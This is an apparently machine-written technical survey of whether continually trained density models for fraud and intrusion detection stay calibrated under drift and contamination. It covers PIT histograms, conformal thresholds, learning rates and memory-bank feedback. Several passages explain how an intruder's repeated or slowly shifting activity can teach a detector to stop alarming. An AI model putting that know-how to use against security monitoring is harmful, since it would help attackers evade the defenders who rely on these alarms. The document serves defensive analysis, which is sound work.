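# Whether a density model that keeps learning from unlabelled behaviour data stays safe and calibrated

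## Density models, data streams and what calibration means

A density model assigns a probability to each event that could happen next, or a probability density where the quantity is continuous. It learns from raw records, so nobody has to mark them as normal or fraudulent. Banks, lenders and security teams fit such models to behaviour data such as payments, log-ins and file accesses. These records arrive in order and without end, as a stream, so an operator can keep training the model after release. Continued training lets the model follow real changes in behaviour, but it can also erase what the model learned earlier, leave it with probabilities that no longer match what happens, or lead it to treat an intruder's habits as ordinary.

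Several recent examples come from finance. In *EventGPT*, Burakov (2026) trained a next-event model on public records of about 100,000 bank clients and listed related models at Nubank, Revolut and Visa. In *CADENCE*, Wu and Huang (2026), at the lender Slope, built a small model that assigns a probability to a business's next payment falling on each of the next 200 days, and to no payment coming. In computer security, Tuor, Baerwolf and colleagues (2017) built a model that kept learning. *Recurrent Neural Network Language Models for Open Vocabulary Event-Level Cyber Anomaly Detection* describes how they fitted a language model to log-in records and updated it after each day on that day's events.

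### Learning without labels

Training needs no labels because the model learns to predict the next event, which the data already contains. The model reads a history and outputs a probability for every possible next event. When the event arrives, the penalty is −log p(next event | history), where p is the probability the model gave that event. The average penalty over all events is the log loss, or cross-entropy, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower it. With natural logarithms, an event given 50% has a penalty of 0.69. One client in Burakov's test data made a type of transaction to which the model had given 1.7%, a penalty of 4.07.

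This penalty is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. If 97% of log-ins succeed, a model that always gives success a probability of 97% has an average loss of 0.135. Giving 99% instead raises the loss to 0.148, and giving 90% raises it to 0.171.

Real models can represent only some distributions, so the best possible one may be out of reach. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model is still close to calibrated if no simple adjustment of its outputs would lower the loss much. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the intuition for language models. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it states 70%, lowering those 70% figures would reduce the loss, so training is unlikely to leave the error uncorrected. The paper proves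 that being calibrated is equivalent to having no simple adjustment of this kind that would reduce the loss. It assumes that training reaches such a state, and its experiments support the assumption. Models trained only to predict text were well calibrated when they answered directly, and later instruction tuning by reinforcement learning broke the calibration.

### Three kinds of density model

A Gaussian mixture adds up several weighted bell curves: p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ), where μₖ is the centre of group k, Cₖ its spread and πₖ its share of the data. One curve might cover morning log-ins and another night-shift log-ins. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (Asadi, 2026) treats each curve as a named regime of normal behaviour and uses −log p(x) as the anomaly score. *Deep Probabilistic Modeling of User Behavior for Anomaly Detection* (Dai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant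 called a mixture density network, in which a neural network sets the centres, spreads and shares from the context.

*Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) defines a normalizing flow as a simple base distribution, such as a standard normal, reshaped by a series of invertible functions. To find the density at x, a program runs the functions backwards to a point z = f(x), computes the base density there, and corrects for how much f stretches the space around x: p(x) = p(z) · |det ∂f/∂x|. For example, if the natural logarithm of file size follows a normal distribution, the density at a given size is the normal density at its logarithm, divided by the size.

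An autoregressive model computes the probability of a long record by predicting each element from the ones before it: p(e₁, …, eₙ) = p(e₁) · p(e₂ | e₁) · … · p(eₙ | e₁, …, eₙ₋₁). Language models do this with pieces of words, and Burakov's model does it with transactions, splitting each into about eight tokens for the time gap, type, amount and so on.

### A company's log-in model

Suppose a company's staff produce 10,000 log-in and file-access events a day. The company trains a density model on past records. Before release, it also sets aside a frozen reserve, which is a batch of trusted events that never changes and is never used for training. It then finds the probability below which 1% of those events fall. After release, any event less probable than that threshold raises an alarm. If behaviour stays the same, there will be about 100 alarms a day.

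The model now has two outputs, a probability (say, 3% that a certain employee's next event involves a payroll file) and an alarm. Either can be wrong without the other. If an update made the probabilities of all rare events ten times too low, the events would keep the same order. A new threshold would then make the alarm flag the same events as before, but the probabilities would still be wrong.

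The company fixed the threshold in advance, which matters because a system that flagged each day's 100 least probable events would raise as many alarms on a quiet day as during a break-in.

Tuor and colleagues ran something close to this on 58 days of real logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include attacks staged by a "red team". Each day their program scored every event with the previous day's model, ranked the events for analysts, and then trained on all of them. The best version, which read each log line in both directions, caught 80% of the attack events by flagging 3% of the data. Its AUROC was 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a random attack event scores as more anomalous than a random ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5. The best version that read only forwards reached 0.96. Attacks made up less than 0.001% of events. At that rate the company would see fewer than one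 attack event in ten days and about 1,000 alarms, so nearly every alarm would be false even with a good model.

### Checking the probabilities

A model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns match the frequencies that occur. For a quantity with a natural order, such as the minutes until an employee's next file access, the standard check is the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the model's cumulative probability at the value that occurred. If the model assigned 80% probability to a wait of ten minutes or less, and the wait was ten minutes, the PIT is 0.8. A calibrated model's PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so if 10,000 of them are plotted in a histogram with ten equal bins, each bin holds about 1,000.

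Different calibration faults give the histogram different shapes. In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) simulated 10,000 outcomes with a true spread of 1 around a correctly centred forecast. When the forecast's spread was too narrow, at 0.75, too many outcomes landed in its tails and the histogram was U-shaped. A spread of 1.25 was too wide and produced a hump in the middle. A sloping histogram indicates bias. If the model regularly predicts waits that are too short, real waits land high in its distribution and the bars rise to the right.

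Coverage summarises the same faults in a single number, the share of outcomes that fall inside the set predicted to contain them. In Gneiting and Ranjan's simulation, an interval meant to contain 90% of outcomes would contain about 78% with the narrow forecast and 96% with the wide one.

The PIT has to be adapted for log-in data, because much of the data consists of counts and categories. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) points out that for whole numbers the plain PIT is uneven even when the forecast is perfect. This can be fixed by picking a random point within the jump in cumulative probability at the observed count. Suppose the model gives 90% to no failed passwords and 8% to exactly one. If one failure occurs, the PIT is a random number between 0.90 and 0.98. The PIT also needs ordered outcomes, but file names have no order, and events that combine a user, a machine,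 an hour and a file have no single order. For these, the operator can group predictions by probability instead. If the model is calibrated, about one in five of all the possibilities to which it gave 20% should happen. All these checks can run on the raw stream, because the stream already contains the outcomes.

A model can have a flat PIT histogram even if its forecasts are uninformative or wrong. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) compares a weather forecast that only repeats long-run averages with a perfect forecast that uses today's data. The two are equally calibrated by this test, but they differ in sharpness, meaning how tightly they concentrate their probability. Similarly, a model that predicted the company-wide mix of events for every employee could pass the PIT check and still miss an accountant who opens source code. Opposite errors can also cancel in the histogram.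 One of Gneiting and Ranjan's forecasts blends the right distribution with a copy shifted up or down at random, and its PIT histogram is flat although the forecast is never quite right.

Burakov's results show a similar gap on bank data. When the model sampled a month ahead, it produced an average of 15.5 transactions per client, and the observed average was also 15.5. But only 46% of the transactions in a sampled month matched, by kind, those in the month that followed. Repeating the client's previous month gave 55%.

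### Checking the alarm

The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary events that the system flags, and the detection rate is the share of unwanted events that it flags. Suppose 10 of the day's 10,000 events belong to an intruder, and the system flags 8 of those and 100 of the other 9,990. The false-alarm rate is then 1.0% and the detection rate is 80%, but only 8 of the 108 alarms are real.

A threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate does not always produce that rate. Asadi set this target on seven public datasets and measured rates between 0.96% and 4.13% on fresh normal data. The highest rate was on the dataset with the most variables, 64. At 4.13%, the company's analysts would face about 413 false alarms a day.

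The conformal p-value makes the threshold depend less on the model's own probabilities. It is based on how a new event's anomaly score ranks among the scores of the frozen reserve: p = (1 + number of reserve events at least as anomalous) / (n + 1), where n is the size of the reserve. If 4 of 999 reserve events are at least as anomalous as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, and the company flags the event. With only 50 reserve events, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, about 2%, so an alarm set at 1% would never go off.

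The guarantee is that, whatever the model, an ordinary event gets a p-value of 1% or less at most 1% of the time. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) stresses that this holds on average over all the reserves the company might have collected, but need not hold for the one it has. For a reserve of 999, the true false-alarm rate is typically between 0.7% and 1.3%. The paper also offers a stricter version that holds for all but a chosen small fraction of reserves.

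Both versions assume that the reserve contains no attacks and that ordinary events still resemble it. If 20 of the 999 reserve events were extreme attacks, a new attack less extreme than those 20 would get a p-value of at least 21/1,000, and the 1% alarm would miss it.

Flagging the least probable events has a more basic problem. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) showed that even a perfect density model does not settle which events are anomalies, because density depends on the scale used to record the data. Suppose file transfers have a density of 0.01 per megabyte at 1 MB and 0.0001 per megabyte at 1,000 MB. The large transfer is a hundred times less dense. If the company records the logarithm of the size instead, the densities become 0.01 and 0.1, and the small transfer now looks rarer. The argument concerns continuous quantities, but discrete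 records involve a similar choice, since a log line that includes the file name is less probable than one that stops at the folder. Which events fall in "the least probable 1%" therefore depends on what someone chose to record and how.

### Drift, contamination and three failures

Drift is a change over time in the distribution the data come from. Much of it is harmless and reflects a real change in ordinary behaviour, such as when the company moves to a new document server and every file path changes. Contamination consists of events in the stream that the model should not learn as normal. It can be accidental, like a faulty script that opens 300 files a night, or planted, like the activity of an intruder with a stolen account.

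A model that keeps learning through all this can fail in three ways, which call for different remedies.

A density model can lose calibration even when it is frozen, because the behaviour it models can still change. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 19.4% against a target of 10% for frozen detectors whose test data had drifted from the training data. Those detectors worked on image, text and document data, so the figure is only a rough guide for behaviour logs, but the same factor would turn the company's 100 daily alarms into 194. Recalibration, which adjusts only the model's outputs, can often repair this. Miscalibration can also stay constant over time. The monitor in *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) ignores constant miscalibration and reacts only when the pattern of PIT values changes.

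A density model that keeps learning can forget routine events that happen rarely. For example, the finance team closes the books each December with steps that nobody uses in June. Eleven months of updates on other events may push the model's probability for those steps towards zero, so that this routine work sets off the alarm the next December. The June data can't be used to detect the loss because those steps don't occur in it.

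The model can also learn unwanted patterns, so that the alarm fails to sound when it should. Unlike the other two failures, this one can happen while the usual measurements improve.

### Calibrated to a contaminated stream

Suppose an intruder with a stolen account copies 20 payroll files in a row every night at two. At first the model gives each copy a probability of 0.0001, well below the threshold, which triggers an alarm. If nobody acts on it and the company trains on the whole stream, the model learns the pattern. Since 19 of the 20 copies are followed by another, the predicted probability of a further copy rises to 95%. The log loss on each of those 19 events falls from 9.2 to 0.05, which lowers the day's average by about 0.017. The 95% is correct, and a PIT histogram or a coverage check would confirm it. The false-alarm rate on ordinary events can stay at 1%. The detection rate has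 fallen sharply, but nobody can compute it from a stream without labels.

The training objective rewards predicting whatever occurs, whether or not it is wanted, so it treats an intruder's routine the same way as a payroll clerk's. The system of Tuor and colleagues uses cross-entropy as both the training loss and the anomaly score. Each nightly update therefore optimizes for lower anomaly scores on all the events it trains on, including any attacks.

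Their detection results were still good. Attack events were extremely rare in those logs, and the program scored each day's events before it trained on them. An intruder who repeats the same steps for months, or who starts close to normal behaviour and moves away slowly, is harder to detect. Tuor and colleagues left deliberate tampering to future work. Their companion paper, *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (2017), notes that attackers often try to mimic typical behaviour closely.

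Calibration and safety are thus separate properties. A model of this kind is safe if events that the operator would not accept as normal raise an alarm, and still do so after updates. Calibration is always relative to some distribution; Nakkiran and colleagues say that their definition "depends crucially on the distribution". The company could ask for calibration to the whole stream or to the stream without the intruder. Here the two differ by 20 events in 10,000, too few to show in a histogram. If the company keeps the payroll copies out of training, the model will predict the raw stream slightly worse, as it should.

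Better statistics on the same data cannot fully close this gap. Balachandran proved that harmless drift and contamination can produce identical unlabelled streams when the unwanted events look exactly like the rarer ordinary ones. Any rule that uses only the stream must then treat both the same way. Telling them apart requires other information, such as a trusted reserve, an analyst's verdict, or a record that the company changed its document server on Monday.

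## Deciding whether the model should keep learning, and how fast

Freezing the model protects it from contamination but leaves it exposed to drift, and continued learning does the reverse. The risk from continued learning depends on how fast the model learns and which parts of the system adapt.

### What freezing costs

Balachandran's frozen detectors each used a threshold fixed once, on training data. Their false-alarm rate was 19.4%, nearly twice the target, and it ranged from 1.3 to 2.2 times the target depending on the kind of data. Setting the threshold on held-out test data brought the rate back to 10.0%.

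The excess came from a change in spread. Balachandran had rescaled the features so that the training data varied equally in every direction, but the test data varied more in some directions than in others. Extra spread pushes ordinary points past a fixed threshold even if the average doesn't move. Re-centring the old reference data therefore removed none of the excess. Correcting the spread as well removed about 75% of it when the correction used the true test values, but only about 38% when it used estimates from the stream.

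A change in spread alters the false alarm rate by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. On a normal curve, the top 10% begins 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, and if the spread grows by 48%, about 19% of points lie beyond that mark. With a threshold set to flag the top 1%, the same growth raises the share flagged to almost 6%. The company with 10,000 events a day would then get nearly 600 false alarms a day instead of 100.

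Balachandran measured a gap between two datasets, which is weak evidence of how quickly a model becomes outdated. Logs from individual computers are better evidence. In *METANOIA*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe a Firefox process that at first connects to one address and reads two network settings files. Later it reads a certificate database and a code library, then writes and runs a program. They count both behaviours as harmless, but a detector trained only on the earlier one flags the later one. Common causes of such changes include new software and a change of work environment.

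Their tests also show how much a frozen reference can depend on a single day. KAIROS, an earlier detector, measures how rare a process or file is by comparing it with a few reference days. With 3 to 5 April 2018 as the reference, it raised one false alarm. It raised 95 with either 2 to 4 April or just 3 and 4 April, both of which leave out 5 April, the last day before the test.

### How fast to learn

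Suppose one department makes 100 file transfers a day and the model tracks the logarithm of their size. It keeps a running mean m, and after each transfer x it applies

m ← (1 − r)m + r·x

where r is the learning rate. At r = 0.01, each transfer supplies 1% of the new mean. Let the unit be the standard deviation of ordinary transfers, so that the noise is 1, and let the true mean rise by v = 0.001 per transfer, or one standard deviation in ten days. With a frozen mean, an alarm set to flag the largest 1% would flag 9% of ordinary transfers after ten days and 37% after twenty.

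A learning model lags too, but its lag stops growing. Each update closes a fraction r of the gap between the model's mean and the true mean, and drift widens the gap by v, so it settles at v/r. At r = 0.01 the gap is 0.1, so the alarm threshold is 2.33 above the model's mean but only 2.23 above the true mean, and the false-alarm rate is about 1.3%. If transfers were shrinking instead, the same lag would lower the rate to about 0.8%, and the alarm would miss some transfers it should catch.

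Faster learning cuts the lag but makes m noisier, because each update mixes in the randomness of one transfer. The variance of m is r/(2 − r), or about r/2 when r is small. The total squared error is then v²/r² + r/2, which is smallest at r = (4v²)^(1/3), here about 0.016.

The learning rate also sets how fast contaminated data changes the model. Suppose an intruder makes a series of transfers at night, each 4 standard deviations above the mean, and the program learns from all of them. Each one moves m closer to the size of the intruder's transfers, until the next one no longer counts as large.

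| Learning rate r | Lag | Total squared error | False-alarm rate | Intruder's transfers before the alarm goes quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 9.2% | 542 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 1.3% | 54 |
| 0.016 | 0.06 | 0.012 | 1.2% | 34 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.053 | 1.2% | 6 |

The last two rates produce the same share of false alarms, but at the faster rate the model stops raising alarms after 6 transfers instead of 34. An operator who tuned the learning rate by watching false alarms would have no reason to choose the slower one.

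The split into noise and lag holds well beyond this example. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (Khodadadian, 2026) proves an upper bound on the error for a wider family of updates. For a running mean, the bound has the same two terms plus one for a bad starting value. The paper also shows that, with Gaussian noise and moderate drift, no method can improve on the tuned constant rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even if it uses future data. The constant is loose, since the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 8,000.

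Events in behaviour logs come in bursts, so successive errors tend to be correlated, and averaging them removes less noise. If the correlation is 0.5 between one error and the next, and halves with each further step, the noise term in Khodadadian's bound triples and the best learning rate in the example falls from 0.016 to about 0.011.

Behaviour can also change suddenly. If a new document server makes every transfer 3 standard deviations larger overnight, the alarm at first flags 75% of ordinary transfers. The gap between the model's mean and the new mean takes 338 transfers, or more than three days, to shrink to 0.1 standard deviations at r = 0.01, and 33 transfers at r = 0.1. Ying and colleagues' system similarly kept raising false alarms for a while after a user changed environment.

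In practice nobody knows v. Khodadadian handles this by running several copies at different rates and giving more weight to those that have been accurate. Judging their accuracy requires extra readings that are correct on average, which a stream with an intruder in it does not provide, so the company would need recent events that it trusts.

For models with many parameters, Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, derive the same trade-off for stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network incrementally. No learning rate reduces the error to zero. Where drift is slow relative to noise, they recommend starting with a high rate and lowering it in stages, each time moving halfway to the best constant value. Their proofs assume a loss with a single bowl-shaped minimum, which neural networks lack, so someone running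 a neural network can use the reasoning but still has to find the rate by experiment.

### Guarantees for tracking a changing source

Another way to cope with unknown drift is to keep several models and switch between them. Theorists measure such methods by regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best alternative in hindsight.

*Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) introduced the classic method, fixed share. Suppose the company keeps 12 monthly snapshots of its model and predicts with a weighted average of their probabilities. After each event, the program multiplies each snapshot's weight by the probability that snapshot gave the event. It then takes a small share α of the total weight and spreads it evenly over all 12. This keeps every weight above zero, so an old snapshot can quickly regain weight if the kind of behaviour it predicts well returns.

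Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, give the guarantee for log loss. Cut t events into m stretches and pick the best of k models for each stretch in hindsight. Fixed share loses at most

m ln k + (t − 1)H

more than that, where H = −α\* ln α − (1 − α\*) ln(1 − α) and α\* is how often the best model really changes. For 12 snapshots, 300,000 events (a month at the company) and four stretches, the bound is about 48 in total, or 0.00016 per event, if α equals α\*. If α is a hundred times too high, it rises to about 331, which is still only 0.001 per event.

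This guarantee holds for any sequence of events, including one that contains an intruder's actions. Suppose one snapshot comes from a month when the intruder was already copying payroll files, and it gives each further copy a probability of 0.95, while the other 11 snapshots give it 0.0001. Even after months of poor predictions, the sharing step keeps that snapshot's weight at around 0.0000008. But each new copy multiplies the snapshot's weight relative to the others by 9,500. After two copies it holds about 99% of the weight, and the average gives the third copy a probability of 0.94. The alarm stops, and regret stays low because the program has switched to the snapshot that best predicts the intruder.

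One fix is to leave the unwanted events out of the score. *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers* (van Erven, Sachs and colleagues, 2021) defines robust regret, which counts only the rounds without outliers, although the learner does not know which rounds those are. The method keeps a list of the k + 1 largest gradients so far, where k is the number of outliers it must tolerate and the size of a gradient measures how strongly an event would change the model. It skips any event whose gradient is more than twice the smallest on the list. The extra regret grows in proportion to the number of outliers, and the paper proves that no method can avoid this in general.

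That proportion matters when contamination is steady. In van Erven and colleagues' bound for gradient descent, the ordinary part grows with the square root of the number of events. With 10 unwanted events a day among the company's 10,000, the part due to outliers is slightly larger than the ordinary part after a month and nearly four times as large after a year. They also find that outliers add less to the bound when they are the extreme values of one fixed distribution, but an intruder has no reason to behave that way. *LEARN* (2024) extends the idea to a target that changes over time, comparing the learner on clean rounds with the best model at each moment, and does not require the number of outliers in advance.

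Low robust regret means that the company's model predicts ordinary events well, but it does not show that the model is safe. The model could still give the intruder's next copy a probability of 95%. To find out whether the alarm still works, the company has to measure the detection rate on events it already knows are unwanted.

### Which part to adapt

The operator can update one part of the system from the stream and keep the rest fixed. The smallest such change is to move only the alarm threshold. Balachandran does this without labels by assuming an upper limit on the share of unwanted events. If at most 5% of the company's events are unwanted, at least 9,500 of each day's 10,000 are ordinary. A threshold that flags 95 events then flags at most 1% of the ordinary ones, even if all 95 are ordinary. Balachandran adds a margin for sampling error. In tests with a limit estimated from the stream,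 this method lowered the average false-alarm rate from 19.4% to 4.2%, below the 10% target. It caught a median of 67% of the anomalies that a threshold set on known ordinary test data would have caught.

At stricter targets, the margin can be too large for the method to work. With one day's 10,000 events, the margin for 95% confidence is 1.4 percentage points, which exceeds the 0.95% of events the company wants to flag, so the method would flag nothing. Using twenty days of events reduces the margin to 0.3 points and lets the alarm flag 0.65%, but the threshold then reflects average behaviour over those twenty days. Moving the threshold also does not correct the model's out-of-date probabilities.

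A memory bank stores examples of ordinary events and scores a new event by its distance from the nearest ones, so the operator can update the detector without retraining by adding examples. In Balachandran's experiments, adding thousands of examples known to be ordinary changed AUROC by less than 0.005. The threshold had been badly wrong, but more data hardly improved the detectors' ranking of events. Real banks do worse because their additions have to be selected automatically, and they can fill up with the wrong examples until the detector collapses.

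These were image, text and document features from pretrained networks. A log-in model may encounter kinds of event that were absent from its training data, so it could gain more from continued learning. But the evidence so far on behaviour data suggests modest gains. *AnoShift* (2022) tests detectors on ten years of network traffic and finds that they get worse over time, and that training methods that account for the shift in the data improve results by up to 3% on average.

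Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, compared a frozen payment-fraud detector with four retrained ones over four successive periods. All were isolation forests, which flag transactions that a few random splits can separate from the rest. They learn without labels but do not output probabilities. Retraining improved the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, by 6.4% to 9.5%. The frozen detector's F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over the four periods. Every retrained detector declined too, including the one trained on the final period, so an outdated model can't explain most of the fall. Fraud was also rarer in the later periods, which lowers F1 by itself. Some of the retrained detectors were trained on data from after the period they were tested on, which is impossible in real use.

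Updating all the model's weights is the option that can correct the probabilities themselves and teach the model new kinds of event. It also risks damaging anything the model has already learned, and it may not reduce false alarms. When Ying and colleagues reduced their system to plain incremental learning, it caught every attack but raised about 340 false alarms per dataset, in roughly half of all 15-minute windows. Only 1.8% of its alarms were real. KAIROS, trained on a fixed batch of past logs, averaged about 7 false alarms on the same data but found only 66% of the windows with attacks. The full system, which adds a way to rehearse old behaviour and two filters for suspicious activity, also averaged about 7 false alarms and found 95% of those windows.

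The threshold may be part of the problem. The system resets it in every window to two standard deviations above that window's average loss, so some events will usually exceed it even on a quiet day. The datasets also cover only six to ten days each, which is too short to show the effect of months of updates.

When a model is retrained on a schedule, the choice of training data takes the place of the learning rate. *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?* (2023) distinguishes training on the full history from training on a sliding window of recent events, and retraining at fixed times from retraining only when a drift detector reacts. In the file-transfer example, a window of N events has the same lag and noise as a learning rate of 2/N, so the best window is about 126 transfers, or a little more than a day. A mean computed from the full history would be 5 standard deviations behind after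 100 days. But the full history includes last December's book-closing, which a window of a day, or even six months, would miss. The company could use a short window for quantities that change quickly, such as the average transfer size, and a long one for routines.

Retraining only when a drift detector fires avoids needless updates, but an intruder's activity can also set off the detector, and the model would then train on that activity. An intruder can't trigger retraining on a fixed schedule, but the model doesn't change between updates. With weekly retraining, the example's lag grows by 0.7 before the next update and the false-alarm rate climbs from 1.2% to about 6%. Adjusting the threshold between updates can hold that rate down, and the week's delay gives analysts time to remove events they have traced to an intruder before the model trains on them.

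## Choosing which events the model may learn from

A model that learns from the stream needs an admission rule to determine which events it may train on. Analysts cannot read 10,000 events a day, so a program has to make most of these decisions. The simplest rule uses the scores the detector already gives every event. The model trains on the events that look ordinary and skips the rest.

Some selection is clearly worthwhile. *ContraLog* (2026) tests a log-file detector with abnormal sequences mixed into its training data. Contamination of up to 2% did moderate harm, but at 5% the F1 score fell to 62%. *Enhancing Autonomous Online Intrusion Detection for IoT* (2026) examines a network-intrusion detector that labels its own training data and keeps every example, however doubtful the label. Its accuracy fell from about 90% at the fifth batch to about 75% at the fiftieth. However, when a detector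 selects its own training examples, its earlier mistakes can lead to further mistakes.

### How one mistake leads to more

*MemStream* (Bhatia, Jain and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem for a detector with a memory bank of recent normal records. A new record replaces the oldest one in the bank if it is close enough to those already stored. If one attack record gets in, the next similar record looks normal because it lies close to the first, so it gets in too, and attacks may eventually fill the whole bank.

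To test this, they planted one attack record in the bank before running the detector on a set of network records. The AUROC was 0.771 with a loose admission threshold and 0.933 with a suitable one. Averaging the distance over the three nearest records, instead of using only the nearest, raised the AUROC with the loose threshold to 0.888, because one bad record is no longer enough to make its neighbours look normal.

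A threshold can also be too strict. On a second network dataset, where traffic drifted, the stricter settings reached an AUROC of 0.938, the same as a bank that never changed, while the loosest setting reached 0.980.

A density model can enter a similar loop without an intruder. Suppose the company fits a normal curve to the logarithm of transfer size, and at each retraining leaves out the transfers in the outer 10% of the current curve. The remaining transfers vary less, so the new curve is narrower and its outer 10% covers more than 10% of real transfers. An alarm set to flag the outer 10% would flag 19% of ordinary transfers after the first retraining, 27% after the second and 34% after the third, and the curve would keep shrinking towards a single point. This happens with a normal curve whenever the company leaves out more than about the outer 8%. If it left out only the outer 1%, the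 shrinking would stop once the curve was about 5% too narrow. If the cut-off stayed at the same transfer sizes, the curve would narrow only at the first retraining.

### An urn model of the loop

Balachandran studied the loop in detectors that use memory banks. One kind of bank stores ordinary events, so that a new event close to them looks normal. The other kind stores supposed outliers, so that a new event close to them looks anomalous. Some detectors keep both, such as the one in *Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection via Test-Time Calibration with Dual Dynamic Dictionaries* (2025). An ordinary event stored in the outlier bank by mistake makes other ordinary events look suspicious, while an intruder's event stored in the ordinary bank makes the intruder look normal. The first mistake produced the worst results, although only the second resembles a density model learning an intruder's habits.

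The same equation describes both banks. It comes from the Pólya urn, a standard model in probability in which someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour, so that the urn's current contents affect what goes in next. Let p be the bank's impurity, meaning the share of its events that do not belong there, and let q(p) be the expected share of mistakes among the next events admitted. If k events enter and the bank then holds n, impurity changes on average by

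(k/n) · (q(p) − p)

Balachandran found that q(p) was very close to a straight line, q(p) = a + b·p, where a is the share of mistakes when the bank is still clean and b measures how strongly existing mistakes cause new ones. Impurity stops changing when a + b·p = p, which gives an equilibrium of a/(1 − b), capped at 100%. The paper proves that impurity converges to this value if the expected share of mistakes depends only on the current impurity.

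When b is close to 1, a small change in the value of a has a large effect. With b = 0.95 and a = 0.02, the equilibrium is 0.02/0.05, so 40% of the bank is wrong. Raising a to 0.05 makes it 0.05/0.05, so the whole bank is wrong. Without feedback (b = 0), the same values of a would give 2% and 5%. If b is 1 or more, any positive value of a eventually fills the bank with mistakes.

With b = 0.95, the bank's impurity also approaches its equilibrium slowly. Suppose the bank is full and each new event replaces a randomly chosen old one. Each time the bank admits as many events as it holds, the gap to the equilibrium closes by only about 5%, so halving it takes about 14 such rounds. A bank heading for 40% impurity could therefore look fairly clean for a long time.

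### The experiment on outlier banks

Balachandran tested these detectors in 96 settings, each pairing a source of ordinary data with a source of outliers. The detectors worked on features, the lists of numbers that an encoder network produces from its inputs. The encoders were vision networks trained on the ordinary images, general-purpose vision networks, text networks and document networks. Outliers made up 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of the stream and arrived evenly mixed or in bursts.

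The outlier bank took in a fixed fraction of every batch, made up of the events that looked most anomalous. In bursty streams with up to 10% contamination, more than 90% of the bank ended up being ordinary data. Mean AUROC was 0.163 lower than for the same detector without a changing bank. At 1% contamination in bursts, performance fell in all 96 settings, by 0.41 in the worst. A repeat with new random seeds gave a smaller mean loss of 0.114.

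The false-alarm rate fell towards zero because the detector came to flag almost nothing, so an operator who watched only that rate would have thought the detector was improving.

Rare, bursty contamination was the worst case because the rule takes a fixed number of events from every batch. Suppose the company processes events in batches of 64 and puts the 7 most anomalous from each batch into an outlier bank. At 1% contamination, 100 batches contain 64 outliers. If these all arrive in one batch, the rule still takes 7 ordinary events from each of the other 99. The bank receives 7 outliers and 693 ordinary events, so 99% of its contents are wrong even if the detector ranks every event perfectly.

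The order matters more at 10% contamination. If the outliers are evenly mixed, a typical batch contains 6 or 7 of them, and a perfect ranking leaves the bank about 18% wrong. If they fill 10 of the 100 batches, the bank is 90% wrong.

Balachandran's fitted values for the outlier bank show the same pattern. The last column applies the formula a/(1 − b) to them.

| Contamination | a | b | Equilibrium impurity |
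|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

At 1% contamination, feedback adds almost nothing. Even with a clean bank, 94% of admissions would be mistakes, because the rule has to admit something and there is rarely an outlier to admit. Feedback matters most at 50% contamination, where it multiplies the effect of *a* by ten, but *a* is then so small that the bank stays mostly correct. In a smaller test on 12 settings, a quota of 5% of each batch lowered AUROC by 0.08, and a quota of 50% lowered it by 0.37.

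The urn model also predicts the contamination rate at which the bank becomes mostly wrong, and its predictions were within a factor of about three in all 96 settings. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the observed rate was about 1%, the lowest Balachandran tested.

These rules simplify the published methods they imitate. *OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) ranks candidates for its outlier bank by comparing them with a fixed set of training images, so mistakes in the bank do not change a candidate's score. The bank's contents do affect which images get in, because a new image must look more anomalous than the least anomalous one stored. The paper still reports that ordinary images built up when the bank was very large, so mistakes can accumulate even without feedback through the scores. Its test with 1% outliers used shuffled order, so it did not cover long stretches without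 outliers. *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses no quota. It adds images to its bank when they are confidently identified as outliers or as ordinary, with a separate threshold for each. But it scores candidates against the bank's current contents, so feedback remains possible.

### Unwanted events in a bank of ordinary behaviour

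In the same bursty streams with up to 10% contamination, AUROC fell by an average of only 0.026 when outliers entered the bank of ordinary events. The quota does little harm here because nearly every batch has plenty of ordinary events to fill it. In the example with 64 outliers in one batch, 99 of the 100 batches had only ordinary events to supply.

Feedback becomes stronger as contamination grows. For the ordinary bank, Balachandran measured b at 0.04 with 5% contamination, 0.56 with 10% and 0.96 with 50%. An attack that produces half a server's traffic for a day is therefore much more dangerous to this kind of bank than a few stray events.

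The detector can also fail completely on one kind of attack while its average performance drops only slightly. If it separated every outlier perfectly at first, and then one in twenty became indistinguishable from ordinary events, AUROC would fall by only 0.025. The payroll intruder's copies make up only 0.2% of the company's events, but that is enough for the model to learn them.

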